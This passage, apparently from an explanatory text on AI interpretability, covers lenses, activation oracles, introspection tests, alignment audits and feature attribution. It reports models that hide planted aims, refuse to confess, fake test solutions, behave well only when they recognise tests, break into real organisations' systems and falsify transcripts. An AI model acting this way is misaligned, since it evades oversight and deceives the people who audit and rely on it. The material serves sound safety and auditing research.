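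The Jacobian lens can also miss information that a model holds in mind but isn't using to choose its next token, but only if that information is stored along directions that have little average effect on what the model says. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) goes too far in arguing that the lens misses all such information because the Jacobian measures only influence on output. The matrix J_ℓ is an average fixed in advance, so the lens can detect a direction that usually affects the output even when it doesn't in the current prompt. In one of the Anthropic experiments, Sonnet copied a sentence about a painting while following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits, and "orange" topped the readout partway through the word "crookedly".

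Some token positions contribute very noisy values that corrupt the average, J_ℓ. To address this, Anthropic described a revised version in October 2026, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readouts. In preliminary tests, it found known intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

### Four claims and four verdicts

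Anthropic asked Neel Nanda to review the paper. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026) separates four claims that readers could easily confuse.

| Claim | Nanda's verdict |
|---|---|
| Scientific: models have an internal space that stores intermediate results during a run | Persuaded, though not of every detail |
| Methodological: the logit lens and J-lens both give access to it, and the J-lens is better | Persuaded |
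| Practical: the J-lens is useful, for example in auditing models | Somewhat persuaded |
| Philosophical: this space is analogous to a global workspace | No strong opinion |

On the scientific claim, he considers a rival account of the swaps, in which a model might represent a general "Frenchness" and add "capital city" to it to get Paris, without first working out that the country is France. Swapping France for China would then change the capital without interrupting any chain of reasoning. He thinks the difference in depth between the two kinds of swap makes this unlikely for Claude. He finds the couplet and the order in which intermediate sums appear during arithmetic even harder to explain this way.

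Nanda expects that in practice the lens will suggest hypotheses an investigator would not have thought of, but will also miss important things and raise many false alarms. He was very impressed that it found "reward" and "bias" in the second model organism. He was less impressed by its result on the first, because he suspects that such broad misalignment is easy to detect. He also warns that training can make a model organism constantly represent the narrow topic it was trained on, which may not happen in ordinary models.

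The philosophical claim concerns function, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences. They found that suppressing the J-space made Sonnet describe its own "stream of consciousness" in flatter, more mechanical language. But suppression had the same effect on Sonnet's description of a person waiting by the phone for bad news, so the result is evidence about how the model writes, not about whether its self-descriptions are true. Nanda says the paper did not change his views on consciousness much.

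### What other groups could reproduce

Nanda and two students, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, from only 25 prompts. They reproduced the results on translation and on recognising misspelt words, and got weaker versions of several others. They could not reproduce the results on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because they made a mistake or because the model is less capable. On two-step questions the swaps worked, but swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step, as the "Frenchness" account predicts. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy to rule out that account.

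Wang and Reid ran a larger set of experiments on the same model.

| Experiment | Claude (%) | Qwen 3.6 27B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to think of a sport, for example, the model ranks the swapped-in one among its top five answers | 88 | 69 |
| Swapping the unspoken step changes the answer to a two-step question | 54 to 70 | 52 |
| The same swap, such as China for France, works for questions about capitals, languages and so on | 40 | 42 |
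| The model names a concept that researchers injected | most trials | 0 |

They also found that removing ten J-space directions left 64 per cent of Qwen's correct answers intact, against 97 per cent when they removed ten directions for random tokens. So the swaps also work in a different developer's model, but the ability to name injected concepts does not carry over to it.

Results on smaller models are more mixed. *JLence*, a reproduction on four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, reports success with five of six findings. It did not reproduce the distinction between flexible and automatic tasks, because swapping "Spanish" for "French" also made the models continue the passage in French. On Gemma 2 9B, removing J-space directions lowered multi-step reasoning performance by 35.6 per cent, only slightly more than the 31.8 per cent for random directions. On the same model,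 swapping "France" for "China" also changed the model's answer for Germany's capital to Beijing. The "France" direction evidently stood for something closer to "European country", so even the word that names a direction can be too narrow a label for it.

In a small independent test on two GPT-2 models, the logit lens beat the J-lens at every layer of one and at 22 of 23 layers of the other. This is weak evidence about large models, because the test mainly scored how well each lens recovered the model's own next token and did not look for intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues report that even in Sonnet, the J-lens does badly at recovering the next token, though it is better at finding intermediate steps. The test also scored predictions of tokens further ahead, where the J-lens should have done better but did not, and this is a failure for models of this size.

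GPT-2 may also be an unusually favourable case for the logit lens, since how the two lenses compare seems to depend on model size. In *JLence*, the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle layers of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. At one layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, however, the J-lens recovered the next token 10.7 per cent of the time and the logit lens 2.7 per cent. The GPT-2 models are even smaller, with 124 and 355 million parameters. Their results are still a good reason not to assume that the J-lens works on every transformer.

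### Asking a second model what an activation means

Researchers use a second language model that takes activations as input and writes sentences. These sentences can express ideas that a list of single tokens can't, such as "the user is probably a nurse".

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train such a model by feeding it activations from the model under study, asking a question in ordinary language and rewarding the right answer. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), the standard recipe combines conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and predicting the text before or after the activations. The prediction task needs no human labels because the text supplies the answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding more varied training data consistently improved the oracles, even on tasks far from their training.

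In one example, a model had learned to play Taboo, where it had to get the user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the game and the word, but anyone who read the model's hints about leaves and trunks could also have guessed "tree". *Building Better Activation Oracles* calls this general problem text inversion. An oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and then answer from that text. Its answers may therefore be correct without revealing anything about the model beyond the text the model had read.

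Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, need no questions. One language model, the verbaliser V, turns an activation h into a description. Another, the reconstructor R, sees only the description and tries to recover the activation:

ĥ = R(V(h)).

The score is higher the closer ĥ is to h, and reinforcement learning trains the two models together to raise it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary of the work, explains that the descriptions are uninformative at first and become more informative as reconstruction improves.

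The score measures how well a description as a whole lets R rebuild the activation, not whether each statement in it is true. Suppose V writes, "A nurse is asking about a dose, and the model suspects a test," and the reconstruction scores 0.80. Removing the words about the dose lowers the score to 0.55, but removing the nurse or the test leaves it at 0.80. Only the words about the dose helped R, and V could have invented the rest without lowering the score. Because V is a language model, its inventions will be fluent and suit the context.

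A statement that does raise the score can still mislead. Because V and R learn together, V could come to use "nurse" to signal a formal tone, and R would reconstruct the activation well from a word that people would misunderstand. A description that merely repeats the prompt might also score well, since the prompt determines the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they train for reconstruction rather than for informative explanations. They say that the explanations still "read as plausible", and they rely on separate evaluations to show that the explanations are informative.

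The J-lens paper warns that both methods risk "confabulations" not grounded in the model's activations. Subhash Kantamneni and Euan Ong worked on all three projects, so the warning does not come from a rival group. Nanda is similarly cautious about a test of the J-lens in which autoencoder descriptions helped determine the right answers. He thinks that agreement between the J-lens and the autoencoder supports both to some extent, but that they may agree partly because both depend on how the model represents its vocabulary.

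### Asking the model itself

Researchers can also ask a model about its own internal state instead of using a second model to describe it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Anthropic, October 2025) reported evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. The main difficulty is knowing whether the model's answer is correct. Concept injection addresses this by adding a known concept to the model's activations and checking whether the model names it.

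Gurnee and colleagues used a version of this test. They told Sonnet that someone might have implanted a thought, asked what it detected, and added the J-lens direction for a word such as "lightning" while Sonnet read the question. Across 100 concepts, Sonnet named the right one in most trials. It did not write "lightning" earlier in its reply. Switching off a small set of attention heads that carry J-space contents between positions lowered the success rate from 54 to 9 per cent, while switching off random heads did not lower it.

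These results show that the report depends on the injected activation. They are weaker evidence of introspection, because a J-lens direction is by definition one that makes the model more likely to say a word. If the reply needs a noun, the injected one is more likely to appear whether or not the model has detected anything. A useful control would be to inject "lightning" and ask for any random word. If "lightning" came up just as often, the original result could be explained without self-monitoring.

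A model can also report an injected thought when there was none. When the researchers injected nothing but began Sonnet's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely answer was "elephant". The J-lens had shown "elephant" while Sonnet was reading the prompt, so the answer may have reflected something in its activations, though nobody had implanted it. An introspection test therefore needs trials with no injection, and a model that can answer "nothing".

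The ability also varies between models for reasons other than size. In Wang and Reid's experiments, only Ouro, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, named injected concepts, and it did so 31 per cent of the time. Ouro runs its layers four times in a loop, and its training requires a readable prediction after each pass. A larger looped model trained without that requirement named none of 97 concepts.

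### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is output, so it needs the same check as any other explanation a model gives of itself. For example, Claude said that it added two numbers by carrying the 1, which was plausible but apparently not how it computed the sum.

Written steps can still help a model reach its answer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, Sonnet lost much less accuracy on school mathematics problems if it wrote out its working than if it answered directly. They suggest that the written text held the intermediate results instead. Nanda considers written reasoning valuable for monitoring because models depend on it for hard problems, which need more steps than a model can take in one run through its layers. He expects models to depend on it less as they come to do more in a single run.

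Even if the working as a whole is necessary, a particular sentence in it may have no effect on the answer. To test a sentence, a researcher can change it, for example from "the train takes 3 hours" to "the train takes 4 hours", and let the model continue. If the final answer depends on that sentence, it should change accordingly.

### Telling reading from invention

When researchers plant a trait in a model, they can check descriptions of the model against a known answer, but a fair test also needs models without the trait. Suppose an oracle produces the description "this model has a hidden aim" for 18 of 20 models that have one and 15 of 20 that don't. It detects 90 per cent of the hidden aims, but it is almost useless because it also reports one in 75 per cent of the models without them. The people or programs judging the descriptions should not know which models have the trait, because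 a judge looking for deception can read it into words like "fake" or "trick".

Text-only baselines show how much the activations add. If an oracle answers 80 per cent of questions correctly and an ordinary language model given only the conversation answers 74 per cent correctly, the oracle's advantage is 6 percentage points. Cases in which the text can't help are an even better test. The prompt "What is 17 times 23?" is the same whether or not the model has a hidden aim, so it cannot explain why "reward" and "bias" appear for one model and not the other. The J-lens result is stronger than the Taboo example on this test.

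Interventions test whether the model uses what the description names. They are most convincing when they produce a specific new answer, as the swap from spider to ant did. The results are harder to interpret when a model writes at length. Nanda points out that removing the direction for a word may only stop the model from writing that word, and that the text a model has already written affects what it does next.

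For the model with the hidden aim, researchers could remove the "reward" and "bias" directions and ask for a recipe in which neither word would naturally occur. If the model stopped adding chocolate, and removing random directions did not have this effect, that would be good evidence that the words name part of what drives the behaviour. If it kept adding chocolate, the words may only reflect what its training was about.

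## Hidden behaviour: what audits find and what a clean result shows

An alignment audit is a search for aims or habits that a model's developers did not intend and that the model may conceal. Auditors can question the model, search its training data or examine its activations. In the J-lens tests on models with hidden traits, the researchers knew which words would indicate those traits, but auditors usually don't know what to look for or whether there is anything to find.

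Internal methods are worth using in an audit only if they reveal something that questioning the model would not. If they reveal nothing, the auditor still has to decide how much more confident to be that the model is safe.

### An auditing game with four teams

In an auditing game, one group plants a trait in a model and other teams try to identify it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. Their model secretly exploited its grader's biases, like the one that added chocolate to recipes. Three of the four teams identified the trait, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026).

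The successful teams had the model's weights and training data. They used SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team, the black-box baseline, could only send the model prompts, and it failed. Internal methods may not explain the difference, because the fourth team also lacked the training data, and searching that data by meaning proved to be a good method by itself. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of having the weights from the effect of having the data.

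### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Human auditors can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a benchmark in which an AI agent does the auditing. They trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They made four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from conversations that demonstrate it, and two from invented documents that describe it. Both models in each pair were trained not to confess, but one had stronger training that also penalised examples of confessions.

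The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. The black-box baseline was an agent that could only chat with the audited model and write that model's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation).

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success (%) |
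|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5 |
| The model's continuations of plain text, from varied prompts by a helper model | 58.0 |
| The model's guesses at what a user would write, from varied prompts | 53.2 |
| Replies whose first words the helper had chosen, from varied prompts | 51.6 |
| Summaries of an earlier automated audit | 30.9 |
| Replies steered towards honesty | 22.3 |

Only the last of these tools is internal, meaning it works on activations. The other four internal tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and a second kind of steering. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent, while the best black-box tool reached 86.6 per cent. The internal tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training.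 On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Internal tools made a large difference in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user raised specific legislation. The chat-only agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs, an agent with SAEs in 8, and an agent with activation oracles in 14. But an agent with either of two black-box tools did so in 15. No internal tool helped to find the bias towards Anthropic researchers. Asking the models to write a user's message revealed it in two of them, in 15 runs for one and 14 for the other, because the messages they wrote came from invented users who worked at Anthropic.

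### From a clue to the right conclusion

Some tools gave the agent good clues that it did not turn into an answer, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. When one model could not solve a programming problem, it wrote the expected test results into its code and presented this as a solution. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for faked solutions.

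Agents also neglected useful tools or followed bad leads. They never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and the agents investigated those instead of the real ones. Agents can also misread evidence from methods that don't examine a model's internals. One agent read summaries of a model's escalating enthusiasm and mistook it for sycophancy.

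A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5 might use more of the clues it finds, and much better models are now available. The tools have also improved. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that agents with natural language autoencoders did better than baselines at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without its training data. This partly answers the doubt about the four-team game. AuditBench still shows that a tool shouldn't be judged by whether its output contains the answer, because the auditor also has to recognise it.

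### When the model won't explain itself

An internal method can get credit for revealing something the model would have said if asked. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder and describe a benchmark designed to remove it. They trained 720 copies of Google's Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no by a hidden rule about ten labelled facts. For a question about breaking a safety policy, for example, the facts included the level of oversight, whether logging was on, and the estimated risk. Each rule was a decision tree that used one to four of the facts.

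A third of the models learned to explain their answers with the true rule, a third learned to give a false explanation that cited unrelated facts, and a third learned no explanations. An auditing agent saw a model's answers to ten inputs and the output of at most one tool, then had to predict the model's answers to 90 more inputs. The table shows the percentage the agent predicted correctly, with margins of error of about 2 points.

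| What the agent saw besides the ten answers | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| SAE features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 72.8 | 74.6 | 75.5 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |

Relevance patching estimates how far each fact pushed the model towards yes or no. It uses gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each part of the input would alter the output. When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them for their reasons worked best. When they gave no reasons or false ones, relevance patching added about 4 or 5 points to the baseline, and the other internal tools added almost nothing.

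Even a program that never looked inside the models achieved a similar gain by assuming that their rules were decision trees. It scored 77.1 per cent without explanations and 78.5 with false ones. Relevance patching was better at showing which facts mattered. Without explanations, its agent scored 78.4 for naming the right facts, compared with 61.6 for the baseline, on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. Much of that advantage disappeared in the predictions because the agent also had to work out the rule's exact thresholds.

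Zhong and colleagues examined why the other tools failed. For the logit lens, 47 per cent of the variation in a fact's score depended on which fact it was, and whether the rule used the fact accounted for only another 2 per cent. For relevance patching, which fact it was accounted for 3 per cent and whether the rule used it accounted for 56 per cent. The lens scores reflected what the input was about, an example of the long-known difference between information that is present and information that a network uses.

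They also derived a limit on what any internal tool can add. Let D be the ten answers, V the model's stated reasons, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's answer to it. If Acc is the accuracy of the best possible auditor, then

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The quantity I measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. If a truthful explanation has already established Y, I is zero and the tool can't help, even if it reads the network accurately. The value of an internal method therefore depends on what questioning has already revealed.

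Real traits rarely take the form of a rule about ten labelled facts, and real auditors, unlike these auditors, can choose their questions. Zhong and colleagues find the poor results worrying because the setting was so favourable.

### Sparse autoencoders on practical tasks

SAEs had already done badly in a test at Google DeepMind. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, then tested them on new kinds of jailbreak. They expected a probe that used a few readable SAE features to be less easily misled by accidental patterns than one that used all the activations. Instead, ordinary linear probes on all the activations did nearly perfectly, and the SAE probes did worse.

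The baseline in this comparison was another internal method, so the result is evidence against SAEs specifically, not against reading activations in general. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise found that simple methods matched SAEs at detecting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team admits that promising results "initially tricked" them and that the improvements disappeared when they looked harder for a good baseline.

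SAEs may be more useful when nobody knows what to look for. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) recommends using them to discover the unexpected, and building a dataset once there is something specific to study. With the model biased against AI regulation, for example, features for AI governance led the agent to ask about policy.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

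The best-known success of internal methods in auditing a commercial model was a simple steering experiment. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction in the model's activations that represented being tested, the measured rate rose to about 8 per cent. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, the best version of this direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

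The experiment is good evidence that the black-box baseline, the original score of 0 per cent, was misleading. It supports the claim that the model's behaviour on these tests depended partly on recognising them.

The 8 per cent figure is a much less certain estimate of how often the model would misbehave if it did not suspect a test. The true rate might be higher, because the steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness. It might also be lower, because pushing activations to unusual values can itself cause bad behaviour. Nanda, Engels and colleagues call ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. One check is to steer along random directions of the same length. If that raised the rate to only 1 per cent, most of the 8 per cent would be related to recognising tests, but if it raised the rate to 7 per cent, the result would be very weak evidence that recognising tests affected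 the model's behaviour. The scenarios were also designed to tempt the model, so neither the 8 per cent nor the rate without steering shows how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

In the audit of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, natural language autoencoders revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so in the transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues corroborated their findings with independent methods.

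### The arithmetic of a clean audit

How much a clean result should reassure an auditor depends on three numbers. The prior is the probability, before the audit, that the model has a hidden trait. Sensitivity is the share of models with the trait that the audit flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of models without it that the audit flags anyway. Bayes' theorem gives

P(trait | clean) = prior × (1 − sensitivity) / [prior × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)].

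If 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden trait, an audit with 80 per cent sensitivity and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate catches 80 of them and misses 20. It also flags 45 of the other 900 models and passes 855. Of the 875 models that get a clean result, 20 (2.3 per cent) have the trait. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that a model has the trait from one in ten to about one in 44.

With a sensitivity of 30 per cent, 70 of the 100 models with the trait would pass. The clean group would then contain 925 models, so a clean result would lower an auditor's estimate of the chance that a model has the trait only from 10 per cent to 7.6 per cent.

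The prior also matters, and it is usually a guess. Someone who starts with a 50 per cent probability that a model has a hidden behaviour should lower it to 17 per cent after a clean result from the better audit. For a single clean result to lower the probability from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the audit's sensitivity would have to be about 99.1 per cent.

A second audit helps most if it misses different models from the first. If two audits each had 80 per cent sensitivity and their errors were independent, together they would leave a risk of about 0.5 per cent. If the second missed the same models as the first, the risk would stay above 2 per cent. Internal methods are therefore worth using even when they are no better than questioning the model, since they may fail in different cases.

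### Why measured sensitivity may not carry over

Researchers can measure sensitivity only on models whose traits they know, which in practice means model organisms. In AuditBench, the average success rate over all tools was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. If an audit had these sensitivities, with the same prior and false-alarm rate, the risk after a clean result would be 5.4 and 8.3 per cent respectively. Nobody knows which group, if either, resembles a model that picked up a bad aim by accident.

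Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they planted each behaviour with a small amount of extra training, which is known to leave readable traces in the activations. A trait that develops gradually over the whole of training might be more diffuse and harder to find. The success rates are also not quite sensitivities, because the agents knew that each model had a planted behaviour and had ten guesses at it. The benchmark includes no models without a planted behaviour, so it can't measure how often an agent would wrongly report one.

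Tests on model organisms could also overstate how well questioning works. A reader of a 2025 essay by Nanda argued that AI companies put far more effort into making a model sound friendly than researchers put into training a model organism. If so, a commercial model's answers may reveal less than a model organism's, while its activations remain just as informative. This is plausible, but AuditBench gives it little support, because stronger training against confession also made the internal tools less helpful.

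### Whether interpretability could ever be reliable enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been the most prominent advocate of interpretability as a safeguard. Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, calls working out what models are thinking "a task of overriding importance". He holds that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful systems. A common argument for this view runs as follows:

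1. A sufficiently capable deceptive model can give whatever answers its examiners hope for.
2. It would find it much harder to fake the internal computations that produce those answers.
3. So to know whether such a model is deceptive, people have to look inside it.

Nanda used to accept this argument but rejects it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda agrees that a model's answers are poor evidence, but thinks the argument's proponents hold internal methods to a lower standard. Superposition and the errors of existing tools prevent confident conclusions even if the model isn't trying to hide anything. Proving that a model isn't deceptive is harder still, because an auditor who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and it isn't clear whether understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the network would be enough.

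One reader of the essay suggested getting around the last problem by understanding 99.9 per cent of a model, then running only that part and leaving out the rest, where deception might be hiding. Nanda doubted that current methods measure understanding well enough for this. For instance, the exact feature strengths in an SAE's reconstruction of an activation can carry information that the features' labels don't mention. Another reader objected that no explanation so far accounts for more than 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny part of a model it describes.

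Nanda's conclusion is narrower than his title, because by "reliable" he means something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He doesn't expect any method to reach that level for a superintelligence without a breakthrough. He still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several, because its errors may differ from those of other methods. He is unsure how far the field could get if AI systems did the research.

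The arithmetic supports Nanda's view on near-certainty, since no audit described so far comes close to 99 per cent sensitivity. But in 2025 he also thought that reading models' written reasoning was an easier place to start, and that part of his case has weakened. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. As models write down less of their reasoning, auditors will learn less from questioning them and reading their transcripts, and the advantage of internal methods could grow.

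### The turn to practical aims

Both laboratories have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced this in December 2025. Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that models had begun to show behaviour worth studying for its own sake, such as recognising tests. Progress on complete explanations had disappointed them, and most existing techniques struggled with large models that act as agents and reason at length. They also cited the errors that remain in SAE reconstructions, and self-repair, which confounds ablation results. After six months of work on SAEs, they felt they had learned little about whether SAEs could make activations readable in general. A few months before the announcement, Nanda had told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

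Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026, after its priorities had shifted over the preceding year for somewhat different reasons. Lindsey attributes the shift less to disappointment than to the company's need for people who could find out why models had attacked real people's systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The team now prioritises work that should help within 6 to 18 months, mainly detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. It is also continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

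Some researchers regret the change. A reader of the DeepMind announcement remarked that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and that demanding practical benefits within ten years steers people away from deep discoveries. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability has to compete with black-box methods that don't have its overhead, so work survives for beating the baseline rather than for producing understanding.

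These are fair objections to using baselines to decide what all researchers should study, but they don't apply to using them in an audit. An audit is meant to determine whether a particular model has a hidden trait, so an auditor has no reason to prefer an elegant method that misses the trait.

### What Claude took to be real

Investigators of real incidents have a harder task than the players of an auditing game, because nobody can tell them afterwards whether they were right. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Carrying on after noticing that the systems were real would have been much worse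 than sincerely mistaking them for simulated ones. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their environment was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

Lindsey lists this assessment among the investigations that the interpretability team put significant effort into, and says that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Activations are well suited to that question in one respect, because anyone with the transcript and the model's weights can run the text through the model again and recompute its activations at any point in the incident.

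Readouts of Claude's activations are harder to interpret. If one contained "simulation", it would be weak evidence of what Claude believed, because the instructions had already said that this was a simulation. A firmer test would compare Claude's activations after a sign of the real internet with its activations after a matching sign that was plainly fictional. Investigators could then suppress or strengthen any representation of "this is real" and see whether Claude's next action changed. This matters because saying that a model *discounted* evidence implies that it would have acted differently if it had given the evidence proper weight. Without such an experiment, internal readings can make one account of Claude's beliefs more likely but can't settle the matter.

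The search for incidents also shows how a clean result can mislead. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which contained a fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Finding all four known cases is encouraging, but a search that detects only 47 per cent of incidents would still find all four one time in twenty, and known cases may be easier to find than unknown ones.

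Other investigators have had no internal evidence. In July 2026, AI agents in a security test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, mainly by reading roughly 1,300 transcripts. METR found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry (2026) notes in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the words "activation" and "interpretability" do not appear in METR's 91-page report. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Investigators can examine a model's internals later only if the developer keeps the weights available as well as the transcripts.

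The question raised by Sonnet 4.5 returned in October 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the UK AI Security Institute had found Claude Mythos 5 taking unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs of a security test. Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of being tested. Repeating the test can't settle the disagreement, because a model that recognises the test would pass it every time. It would be more informative to suppress the newer models' representation of being tested, and to suppress random directions as a control. If the bad behaviour returned only when that representation was suppressed,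 awareness would be the better explanation.

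## Explanations given to people affected by a decision

A bank that refuses someone a loan usually gives only a sentence or two of explanation, such as "The main reasons were your income and your payment history." Most explanations in credit, hiring and medicine are likewise claims that certain inputs produced the result. For a chest X-ray, the inputs are pixels, and the explanation is often a heat map laid over the image.

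These claims come from input attribution methods. The "influence" they score can mean several things, but the score rarely comes with a statement of which one it measures.

### Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values

Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant a score f(x), where x₁, x₂ and so on are inputs such as income. The simplest attribution is the gradient,

gradientⱼ = ∂f/∂xⱼ,

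which measures how fast the score changes when input j changes slightly. If the score rises by one point per €1,000 of income up to €40,000 and then stays level, the gradient for an applicant who earns €50,000 is zero. Yet the same applicant with no income would score 40 points less.

Integrated gradients capture that difference. The method needs a baseline b, here an applicant with no income, and averages the gradient along the straight line from b to x:

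IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ(b + α(x − b)) dα.

As income rises from 0 to 50 (in thousands of euros), the slope is 1 up to 40 and 0 after that, so income gets 50 × 0.8 = 40 points. This income is worth 40 points compared with having none, and a small rise would add nothing. But an applicant who sees only "income: +40" could easily conclude that earning more would help.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The calculation reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the expected score, and averages over every possible order. With p inputs,

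φⱼ = sum over all sets S without j of [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)].

In this formula, v(S) is the expected score when only the inputs in S are known, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. SHAP, a popular method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values.

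### An input and its copy

The Shapley formula doesn't specify what score to expect when some inputs are unknown. Suppose a model's score is the applicant's income in thousands, and the bank's records also contain an exact copy of the income column, which the model ignores. The average income is 40, and this applicant's is 50.

The interventional variant fills in unknown inputs with values drawn from all applicants, while the conditional variant draws them only from applicants who share the known values.

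| | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score, nothing known | 40 | 40 |
| Only income known | 50 | 50 |
| Only the copy known | 40 | 50 |
| Both known | 50 | 50 |
| **Credit to income** | **10** | **5** |
| **Credit to the copy** | **0** | **5** |

The variants differ in the third row. Under the conditional rule, anyone who knows that the copy is 50 also knows that income is 50. The copy therefore adds 10 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average over the two possible orders is 5. Under the interventional rule, it adds nothing in either order.

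Both variants are correct, but they measure different things. The interventional value shows whether the model's calculation uses the column, while the conditional value shows how much information the column gives about the score. On Pearl's ladder, the first concerns intervention and the second concerns association.

The choice of variant matters most in complaints about discrimination. Suppose a hiring model's inputs include years of unbroken employment but not the applicant's sex. If women in the data have more career breaks, the conditional variant gives sex some credit for the score, while the interventional variant gives it none. If a woman complained that women score lower, the employer could truthfully reply that sex received zero credit under the interventional variant.

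Each variant also has a technical weakness. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that the conditional one can give large credit to completely irrelevant inputs. The interventional one runs the model on people who can't exist, such as an applicant whose income is 50 in one input and 40 in a copy of that input. A neural network may behave oddly on such inputs, just as it may when an ablation sets a neuron to a value the neuron never otherwise takes. And a company that wants to hide what its model relies on can build the model so that its attributions don't reveal it.

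### The impossibility theorem

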